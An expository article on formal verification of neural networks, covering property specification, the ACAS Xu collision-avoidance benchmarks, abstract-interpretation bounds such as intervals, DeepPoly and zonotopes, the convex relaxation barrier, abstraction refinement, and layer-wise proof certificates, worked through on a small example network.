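# Formal verification of neural networks: certificates, abstraction, and repair by retraining

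## What does it mean to prove that a neural network has a property?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification. Computer scientists developed it for hand-written software. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Over the past decade, researchers have extended the method to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. A *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network and a claim about its outputs, and tries either to prove the claim for every input in a stated set or to find an input that breaks it. The field also covers how to store a proof so that others can check it, and how to change a network whose proof has failed.

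Proving a program fully correct requires an exact definition of what it should do. Turing could give one for the factorial, but nobody can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks for the job. An image classifier therefore cannot be proved fully correct. Albarghouthi argues that we can instead pick out particular things that a network should always or never do, and prove those.

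### The network as a function

A *feedforward* network computes its output in one pass, layer by layer, without loops. Each layer does two things to the list of numbers it receives. An *affine* step multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, so that each neuron gets a weighted sum of the values before it. An *activation* step then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum separately. The most common choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. If h⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the values that leave layer i, and h⁽⁰⁾ for the input x, then

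h⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ⁱ⁾ h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾).

The output layer usually has only the affine step. Many authors count the affine step and the ReLU as one layer, but Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, count them as two. This is more convenient for proofs because the affine step is linear and easy to handle, while every ReLU puts a bend in the function.

The worked examples from here on use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

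h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The input (0.5, −0.25), for instance, gives h₁ = 0.25, h₂ = 0.75 and y = 1. (A survey by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), *When to Trust AI*, uses the same hidden layer in its own running example.)

The largest value y can take on the square of allowed inputs is 2. There are four cases, depending on the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If both are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The network reaches 2 along the whole edge where x₁ = 1.

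### Properties and their violations

A *property* has two parts: a *precondition*, which picks out a set of inputs, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. The property holds if

for every x: if x meets the precondition, then f(x) meets the postcondition.

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) states the same requirement in terms of sets, saying that the set of outputs the network produces from inputs that satisfy the precondition must lie inside the set the postcondition allows. For the small network, the precondition is always the square −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The test cases are four postconditions.

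| Claim about every input in the square | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4 | true | 2 above the real maximum |
| y ≤ 3 | true | 1 above the real maximum |
| y ≤ 2 | true | exactly the real maximum |
| y ≤ 1.5 | false | the input (1, 0) gives y = 2 |

Only the last of these is false, but the other three are not equally easy to prove. A crude upper bound on the network's output may be enough to prove y ≤ 4, but proving y ≤ 2 requires a bound with no error.

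Verifiers usually work on the negation of the property. To settle y ≤ 1.5, a verifier looks for an input in the square with y > 1.5. In general, it looks for a *counterexample*, an input x that meets the precondition while f(x) breaks the postcondition. Verifiers report their answers in terms from satisfiability, the branch of logic concerned with whether a set of constraints has a solution. "Sat" means that the constraints have a solution, so the verifier has found a counterexample and the property is false. "Unsat" means that they have none, so the property holds. The names confuse newcomers because "unsatisfiable" is the result that proves the property. The field's yearly competition also follows this convention. In the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification file describes the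 counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

A third possible outcome is that the verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time, which leaves the property unresolved. A timeout is not evidence for or against the network's safety.

A "sat" answer is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" answer. To confirm that y ≤ 1.5 is false, anyone can run the network on (1, 0) and see that it outputs 2. No single input can confirm an "unsat" answer, so the user must either trust the verifier or ask for some record of the proof.

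A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that returns "unknown" for every property is sound. A more useful verifier that is sound but incomplete might prove y ≤ 4 for the small network and return "unknown" for y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, although both are true. A complete verifier must eventually prove all three and reject y ≤ 1.5. Deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a complete verifier can take longer than any user will wait.

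### Safety: the collision-avoidance networks

A *safety* or *reachability* property, the kind closest to ordinary engineering, requires the outputs to stay in one range whenever the inputs lie in another. The four claims about y are examples. The standard real example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), whose verifier was one of the first that could handle networks with hundreds of neurons.

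Their subject was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells the aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement; the networks together take up less than three megabytes. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs:

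- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

Six hidden layers follow, with 300 ReLU neurons in all. The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system selects the advisory with the *lowest* score. Most classifiers select the highest, and readers of later papers need to check which rule is in use. Pham and Sun, for example, restate one of the properties with a rule that picks the highest score. Proving that clear of conflict never has the lowest score is different from proving that it never has the highest.

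Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network never advises clear of conflict. In numbers, with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

- precondition: 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ angle to intruder ≤ 0.06, intruder's relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960
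- postcondition: the score for clear of conflict is not the minimal score

A relative heading of 3.10 radians is about 178 degrees, so the two aircraft are nearly head-on. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. It excludes the three used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation, presumably because "no turn needed" can be sensible advice in those cases.

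The verifier returned "unsat" for property 3 on all 42 networks. Other results were more mixed. Property 1, which bounds the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is distant and slow, held on 41 networks and timed out on four. Property 8, which says that after a weak-left advisory and with a large vertical separation the network either repeats the advisory or gives the all-clear, was false on the one network it applied to. Property 2, which says that clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples to property 2 therefore revealed a problem with the specification. Choosing the right property to check takes knowledge of aircraft, and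 Albarghouthi is among those who think that this is harder than proving it.

The ACAS Xu networks are small, but they remain a benchmark. The 2026 competition included all 45 networks and ten properties, in 186 tasks.

### Robustness: one input and its neighbourhood

For images there is rarely anything as crisp as "distance between 1500 and 1800 feet", because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers fall back on a property that they can state for any classifier. Take one input x₀, and require that no small change to it alters the label:

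for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the precondition allows every pixel to move by up to ε at once. This property is called *local robustness* because it concerns one chosen point. Katz and colleagues tested it at five points of one ACAS Xu network, with five values of ε. At one of the points, no change up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but some change up to 0.05 did. Further bisection could narrow that gap to any desired width.

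The definition requires only that the network give x₀ and its neighbours the same label, so the property holds even if that label is wrong. Kwiatkowska and Zhang close this gap by replacing class(f(x₀)) with the true label of x₀. Robustness alone is still a weak requirement. Singh and colleagues point out that a network that gives every input the same label is robust but nearly useless.

### Fairness: two inputs at once

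Safety and robustness need only one run of the network per test. Individual fairness compares two. It requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision:

for every x and x′ in the domain X: if x and x′ differ only in the protected attribute, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness, which concerns statistics over whole demographic groups. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate individual fairness with a toy hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender (0 for female, 1 for male), and years of experience from 0 to 5. This gives sixty possible applicants, or thirty pairs that differ only in gender. The network rejects both applicants with a score of 1 and five years' experience, which is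 fair in this sense. With a score of 1 and three years' experience, it accepts the woman and rejects the man, so the pair is a counterexample to individual fairness, though neither decision alone would show a violation.

Enumerating thirty pairs is quick, but if the attributes are real numbers, there are infinitely many pairs. Widening a robustness verifier's neighbourhood to the whole domain doesn't help, because the verifier would then try to prove that *every* applicant gets the same answer. The usual solution is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network and add constraints linking their inputs. Kim and colleagues gave such a doubled network to α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, which found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness. *Fairify*, a verifier from 2022, instead passes the fairness question directly to a general-purpose solver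 for logic and arithmetic, but in the tests by Kim and colleagues it could certify only networks of up to about a hundred neurons.

Fairness also has a local version, which concerns one given person and their counterpart. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, note that the global version implies the local one but not the reverse, because a network can treat one applicant fairly and another unfairly. Two-run properties were awkward to write down until recently. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old specification format could not express several applications of the same network, but the version released in 2026 can.

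### Why testing cannot stand in for a proof

Testing can refute a property, but it cannot prove one over a continuous set of inputs, since any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many inputs untried. For example, the claim that y ≤ 1.99 on the square is false, but the inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1, covering about 0.25% of the area. A test of 100 random inputs will miss the strip entirely about 78% of the time. With five input variables, or the 784 pixels of a small image, there is far more room for such strips.

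The developers of the collision-avoidance system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient as proof for networks that respond to continuously varying inputs. The simulations had already exposed the fault behind the failure of property 8. However, finding no fault in simulation could not have justified the "unsat" result for property 3.

Better sampling makes it less likely that a violation is missed, but it doesn't prove that none exists. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, spreads its samples evenly over the input set and then searches from the most promising ones for more extreme outputs. It answers "unsat" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range can be smaller than the true range but never larger, so the tool's own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these answers high-confidence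 but unsound.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the inputs that satisfy its precondition. The small network's output never exceeds 2 on the square, but the input (3, 0), which lies outside the square, gives y = 6. This is more than any of the four claims allows, but it doesn't contradict them because none of them covers that input. Similarly, a proof that a network is robust around one photograph doesn't guarantee that it is robust around another.

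Property 3 is narrower than its wording suggests. At the speeds in its precondition, two aircraft flying head-on from 1800 feet apart meet in less than a second. The proof does not cover an intruder at 1801 feet, or one that flies slightly slower. Within the precondition, it rules out only one advisory and permits all four turns, regardless of which is right. It also covers only the network's scores. Katz and colleagues left to future work the proof that an aircraft following the advisories avoids the collision.

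## How does abstraction cover all inputs at once?

A verifier cannot run a network on every point of the square, so it calculates with sets of points instead. It starts with a set that contains all the allowed inputs. For each layer in turn, it computes a set that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous set. It then compares the last set with the postcondition. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this technique, called *abstract interpretation*, for ordinary programs in 1977, and Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 with an analyser named AI2.

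The exact set of values a layer can produce is usually too complicated to write down, because every ReLU can add another fold to it. The verifier therefore uses only one simple kind of set, such as boxes, called its *abstract domain*. It replaces each layer with an *abstract transformer*, a rule that turns one set of this kind into another. A transformer is sound if the new set contains every value the layer can produce from values in the old set, even if it also contains others.

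If every transformer is sound, so is the chain of them. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, express the resulting test as two inclusions. Let X be the inputs that meet the precondition, A the final abstract set, and P the outputs that the postcondition allows:

f(X) ⊆ A and A ⊆ P.

The soundness of the transformers guarantees the first inclusion, and the verifier checks the second. Together, the two inclusions imply f(X) ⊆ P, which is the property to be verified.

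When the second inclusion fails, A contains a forbidden output, but there may be no real input that leads to it. If there is none, the output is a *spurious counterexample*, one that exists only in the abstraction. The failed inclusion doesn't distinguish this case from a real violation, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each neuron its own lower and upper limits. A neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, a = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, is its *pre-activation*. To find the upper limit of a, the verifier uses the upper limit of each hⱼ with a positive weight and the lower limit of each hⱼ with a negative weight. It swaps these to find the lower limit. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Researchers call this method *interval bound propagation*, or IBP, and it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *Neural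 Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and least precise of the common methods.

On the running network the calculation takes four lines:

- inputs: x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]
- pre-activations: a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2]
- hidden values: h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2]
- output: y lies in [0, 4]

This proves y ≤ 4. For the other three claims the verifier answers "unknown".

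The intervals for the hidden neurons are exact. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, and (1, −1) gives h₂ = 2. Adding the intervals introduces the error, because y can reach 4 only if both neurons equal 2 for the same input, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. The hidden values depend on x₂ in opposite directions, and two separate intervals cannot record this correlation.

### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

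CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) preserve much of the correlation. Both methods bound each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons and substitute numbers only at the end. DeepPoly is a restricted form of the polyhedra domain that Cousot and Halbwachs introduced in 1978. A general polyhedron can have any number of linear constraints, so working with it takes a lot of computation. Albarghouthi notes that DeepPoly reduces the computation by limiting the number of constraints.

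An affine step is already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. If a neuron's pre-activation a lies in [l, u] and l ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) = a. If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) = 0. The difficult case is the *unstable* neuron, with l < 0 < u. Here the verifier draws a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above this line:

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

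Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below, because αa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative.

In the running network both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper line is a/2 + 1. Substituting back to the inputs gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

and the sum is y ≤ x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. The input x₂ cancels here exactly as it does in the real network, so the bound no longer relies on x₂ having two values at once. The verifier can now prove y ≤ 3. The remaining error comes from the straight lines. At (1, 0) both pre-activations are 1 and so are the true hidden values, but the line allows 1.5 for each.

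In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the general procedure in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier starts with the output written as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with the neuron's upper line if its coefficient is positive and with the lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only inputs remain. Each line depends on its neuron's limits l and u, so the verifier must first do the same calculation for every hidden neuron, starting from the first layer. A large network can require millions of these smaller calculations.

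The method has long been too slow for networks of more than moderate size. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues observed that much of the work is finding which neurons' bounds refer to which others, and that this often depends only on the architecture, not on the weights or the input set. Their system, Scepter, does this part once and generates a program for the remaining numerical work. It completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison completed had about 968,000. The bounds may still be too loose to prove anything, but a faster analysis leads to more proofs when a verifier repeats it on many small pieces of the input set. In one such test, with 25 seconds per property, the procedure proved 68 properties using Scepter on which it timed out using auto_LiRPA, an established library.

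### Zonotopes and star sets

A *zonotope* represents each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise variables ε₁, ε₂, …, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a variable, which records the correlation between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that zonotopes suit neural networks because affine steps and stable ReLUs are exact, and only an unstable ReLU needs an approximation. The approximation is a band of constant width around the ReLU, and each band adds one new noise variable.

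For the running network, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. The band for both neurons lies between a/2 and a/2 + 1, so

h₁ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2 and h₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2.

Adding them gives y = 1 + ε₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound matches DeepPoly's, but the lower bound is looser than the 0 that plain intervals gave. A zonotope's lower line must be parallel to its upper line, and here the lower line falls below zero, which a ReLU output never does. DeepPoly and CROWN don't require the lines to be parallel, and according to Salman and colleagues they verify more as a result.

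Another remedy is to keep the zonotope and add constraints to it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses *constrained zonotopes*, which add two linear constraints for each unstable neuron: its output must be at least 0 and at least its pre-activation. In the example, this brings the lower limit of y back to 0. Tran and colleagues developed a similar representation, *star sets*, for their tool NNV. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of basis vectors, where the weights can be subject to any linear constraints. To find a neuron's limits, the tool may have to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which is slower than reading the limits off a zonotope. The same group's ImageStars extend star sets to convolutional networks, and *NNV3* (2026) extends the tool to further architectures.

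Some recent domains address a different question as well as using differently shaped sets. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) follows how the probability density of the inputs moves through the network. This can help estimate how likely a violation is, which is different from ruling one out.

### Choosing the slopes

DeepPoly and CROWN use simple rules to fix the slope α of each lower line. Every value between 0 and 1 is sound, but the best value depends on what the verifier is trying to prove. Suppose that it wants a lower limit on y and uses the same α for both hidden neurons:

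y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁.

On the full square, x₁ can be −1, so the lower bound on y is −2α. The best choice is α = 0, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. On the strip where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, both neurons are still unstable, but the lower bound is α. The best choice is then α = 1, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 1. Always choosing α = 0 would give only y ≥ 0 on the strip.

α-CROWN treats all the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks. Every α in the permitted range gives a correct bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. In the example network, the slopes don't affect the upper limit on y, because both hidden neurons enter y with a positive weight and only the upper lines matter. The limit stays at 3.

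Gradient descent also may not find the best bound. *Fit-LRP* (2026) instead computes the final linear bound by exact optimisation, for safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems. The paper reports that this sharply reduces the number of subproblems, and that its CPU implementation can outperform the leading GPU tools on some of the hardest tasks. Its linear programs do not yet run on GPUs, which limits its use on larger systems.

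### What intervals can never prove

A network can fail an interval proof because of its particular weights, while another network that computes the same function might pass. But *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that, for one data set of three points on a line, no ReLU network of any depth or shape allows interval analysis to prove robustness in every neighbourhood of each point, up to the border with the next point's region.

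An earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function, some network approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds. This is compatible with the later result because the bounds can still have a small error. A classifier's output changes sign at the border between two classes, so it is close to zero just beside the border, where even a small error in the bounds can give the wrong sign.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit remains even if the neighbourhoods stay well apart. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and ask for a proof that the label is constant within a radius α of each point. For any α up to 1, no network with one hidden layer can pass the interval test once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 0.5.

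The reason is a loss of cancellation, as in the running network. The function must rise and fall repeatedly to follow the alternating labels, so its neurons must contribute slopes of both signs. These slopes largely cancel in the real function, but interval analysis adds up their absolute values. The total grows with the number of points, until the computed interval at one end of the row includes both labels. The same paper shows that one-hidden-layer networks can classify all these points robustly, so the obstacle is the method of proof, and a more precise domain than intervals may succeed.

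### The convex barrier

Relaxing each ReLU separately limits how tight linear bounds can be. For an unstable neuron, the tightest convex region around the graph of the ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and a and above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). DeepPoly, CROWN and the zonotope methods all use regions that contain this triangle. A verifier could instead use the triangle itself for every neuron and solve one large linear program. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds than this program. The theorem also limits the bounds from verifiers that work on the *dual*, an equivalent form of the optimisation problem.

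The barrier applies to the running network. At the input (1, 0), the true hidden values are both 1, but the triangles also allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, which gives y = 3. So even solving the linear program exactly cannot prove y ≤ 2.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much this matters in practice. They solved the optimal relaxation exactly for a range of networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), some with ordinary training and others with training for robustness. For each test image, the relaxation gives a distance within which no counterexample exists. An attack by projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful change to the image, gives a distance at which one does exist. The attack's distance was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true limit lies between the two, so a weak attack could explain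 part of the gap. But where the researchers had exact answers from a complete verifier, the optimal relaxation was not much closer to them than an older, faster method by Wong and Kolter, so solving the same relaxation more accurately brings little improvement.

### Getting past the barrier

The theorem covers only methods that look at a ReLU as a function of one number, its pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) escapes it with one neuron at a time by looking at the ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs. In the running network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 1 + x₂, and 1 + x₂ is never negative, so

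h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

By the same argument, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. The older upper line for h₁, 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. Both of these are valid bounds, so the smaller one is also valid, and it is never worse than their average. A neuron with many inputs has too many such bounds to list, and the practical difficulty is finding the useful ones quickly. The paper reports that its fast propagation algorithm beat the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier on a standard set of networks.

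*Multi-neuron* constraints limit several neurons jointly. Singh, Ganvir and their co-authors proposed this approach in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, and a later system, PRIMA, computes the joint regions approximately so that the method can handle larger networks. For the running network, the useful joint constraint is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The constraint holds because h₁ + h₂ always equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and each of these is at most x₁ + 1 on the square. It again gives y ≤ 2. The constraint depends on a bound that links the two pre-activations, |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2. If the verifier had only the separate bounds that place each in [−2, 2], it would have to allow both to equal 2, and a joint constraint would be no tighter than two separate ones. The computation required rises steeply with the number of neurons in a group, so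 such verifiers use small groups or approximate regions.

A verifier can also improve a weak relaxation by applying it to fewer inputs. *Out of the Shadows* encloses the set of inputs that could lead to an unsafe output, discards the rest, and repeats the analysis on what remains. For example, this approach can prove the claim y ≤ 2.5. The linear bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any violation must have x₁ > 0.5. On that strip the pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line becomes 0.8a + 0.4. This gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The same process does not prove y ≤ 2, because each round halves the width of the remaining strip but never empties it. *CLIP-and-Verify* similarly uses linear constraints to remove irrelevant inputs and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, and combines this with splitting the task into cases.

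### Replacing the network by a smaller one

Abstraction has a second meaning in this field. So far the network has stayed the same while the verifier simplified the sets of values that pass through it. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplify the network itself. For a property of the form y ≤ c, they build a smaller network N̄ whose output is never below that of the original network N:

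N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every allowed input x.

If a verifier proves N̄(x) ≤ c, then N(x) ≤ c. Other kinds of properties can be put in this form by adding a few neurons at the output.

The method builds the smaller network by merging neurons in the same layer. Merging two neurons is safe only if they affect the output in the same direction, so the method first separates neurons that raise the output when their value rises from those that lower it. It also requires all of a neuron's outgoing weights to have the same sign. The method splits a neuron with mixed effects into at most four copies, each of which keeps all the incoming weights and takes some of the outgoing ones. This splitting doesn't change the function the network computes.

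For two neurons that push the output up, the merged neuron gets

- from each neuron in the layer before, the larger of the two incoming weights
- to each neuron in the layer after, the sum of the two outgoing weights

For neurons that push the output down, the rule uses the smaller incoming weight. The first rule, for neurons that push the output up, is sound because the merged neuron never lowers the output. If the values from the previous layer are ReLU outputs, they are never negative, so using the larger weights makes the merged neuron's value v at least as large as v₁ and v₂, the values it replaces. If the outgoing weights w₁ and w₂ are positive, then (w₁ + w₂)v ≥ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂. The next layer's neurons receive at least as much as before, and they also push the output up, so the output does not decrease. Negative outgoing weights lead to neurons that push the output down. These neurons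 receive no more than before, so the output does not decrease in this case either.

The merge requires non-negative incoming values. In the running network, the incoming weights are (1, 1) for h₁ and (1, −1) for h₂. Merging the two neurons directly gives 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 at (1, −1), where the real output is 2. The merge fails because x₂ can be negative. Shifting the inputs to p = x₁ + 1 and q = x₂ + 1, which lie in [0, 2], fixes the problem. The pre-activations are then p + q − 2 and p − q, and if the rule takes the larger constant as well as the larger weights, the merged network is 2·ReLU(p + q). This is a sound abstraction, but its maximum is 8, worse than the 4 from intervals. A network with two hidden neurons has little redundancy to remove, so any gain has to come from large networks with many similar neurons.

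### Refinement guided by spurious counterexamples

If the verifier finds an input x with N̄(x) > c, the method runs the original network on x. If N(x) > c too, the counterexample is real and the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method undoes part of the merging and tries again. In the running example, the input (1, 1) gives 8 in the merged network and 2 in the original, so it is a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 4. Separating the two neurons restores the original network.

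This loop is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR. Clarke and colleagues had developed it for conventional verification, and Pulina and Tacchella had already tried it in 2010 on networks with a few dozen neurons. Each refinement produces a network whose output lies between the outputs of N and the previous N̄. The loop ends because no merged neurons are left after finitely many refinements. If the underlying verifier is sound and complete, so is the whole procedure.

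The spurious counterexample also helps choose which neuron to separate. For every original neuron and each of its incoming weights, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change that merging made to the weight by the change it made to the neuron's value on the counterexample x. The neuron with the largest product leaves its group. In their example, a merged neuron stands for three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so its weights are (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The first neuron therefore separates, and the other two stay merged.

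The experiments used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with the complete verifier Marabou as the underlying engine and a 20-hour time limit. The researchers first compared two ways to start the loop. The first merged every neuron the rules allow, which leaves at most four in each hidden layer. The second stopped merging as soon as the abstraction violated the property at one of a set of sample inputs. They expected the second to do better, but the first was almost always faster, perhaps because very small networks take so little time to check that extra rounds hardly matter. They then compared the first method with Marabou alone.

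| Test | Solved with merging | Solved by Marabou alone | Median time with merging | Median time, Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 queries: two properties on each of 45 networks | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 robustness queries: 20 inputs per network, changes up to 0.1 | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only the queries that both versions solved. On the first set, merging was about sixty times faster and solved 23 more queries. On the second set, the robustness queries, it was also far faster but solved 88 fewer. Anyone who needs an answer to every query would prefer Marabou alone for the second set, or would run both.

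The sizes of the final networks complicate the explanation. In the robustness test they averaged 104 neurons, against 310 in the originals (counting inputs and outputs), so the proofs did come from smaller networks. In the first test they averaged 385, more than in the originals, because the copying done before merging can make a network up to four times larger. Elboher and colleagues suggest, without having tested it separately, that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

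Faster bound propagation has since changed the baseline for comparison. In the 2026 competition runtimes that Ladner and colleagues list, the verifier α,β-CROWN settles many ACAS Xu tasks in under three seconds, though the tasks and machines differ from those in the merging experiments.

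## What is a certificate made of one constraint per neuron?

Bound propagation computes limits for every neuron, but the verifier often reports only "unsat" or "unknown". If it also saves the limits, they serve as a record of its proof. Pham and Sun call this record a *certificate* and propose that a verified network come with one for each proved property.

Let xˡ be the list of values that enter layer l, and fˡ the function that the layer computes, so that xˡ⁺¹ = fˡ(xˡ). The input is x⁰ and the output is xᵏ. A certificate is a sequence of constraints φ⁰, φ¹, …, φᵏ, in which φˡ restricts only the values xˡ, and which meets two conditions:

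- for every l from 0 to k − 1, if xˡ meets φˡ, then fˡ(xˡ) meets φˡ⁺¹
- if xᵏ meets φᵏ, then the postcondition holds

The first constraint, φ⁰, is the precondition. If an input meets it, the values after the first layer meet φ¹, the values after the second meet φ², and so on until the output meets φᵏ and therefore the postcondition.

The definition allows any form of constraint, but Pham and Sun use one interval per neuron. They give part of a certificate for property 3 on an ACAS Xu network. The network has 13 layers, counting affine steps and ReLUs separately, so the certificate has 14 constraints, with 610 intervals in total. The last constraint puts the score for clear of conflict between −3.3497 and 1.7532, and the score for weak right between 2.0411 and 2.3862. Weak right therefore always scores higher. Since their version chooses the advisory with the highest score, the network never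 advises clear of conflict.

A certificate covers one property of one network, so Pham and Sun store 25 certificates to record that a digit classifier is robust around 25 chosen images.

Other authors use the word differently. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call any provable guarantee about a network's decisions "certification". In control theory, a certificate is usually a Lyapunov or barrier function, often a trained network, whose values prove that a physical system stays stable or safe. The "neural certificate" in *Let a neural network be your invariant* (2025) is similarly a trained network that serves as the proof, in this case for verifying a hardware design.

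### Checking one layer at a time

To check a certificate, a third party needs the network's weights, the property and the list of constraints, but not the verifier. The *local check* for a layer tests whether the constraints on its inputs, together with the layer's function, imply the constraints on its outputs. If the constraints are intervals, the checker does one step of interval propagation and tests whether each result lies inside the neuron's stored interval. All the local checks together take about as much computation as one run of interval propagation, however long the verifier took to find the intervals.

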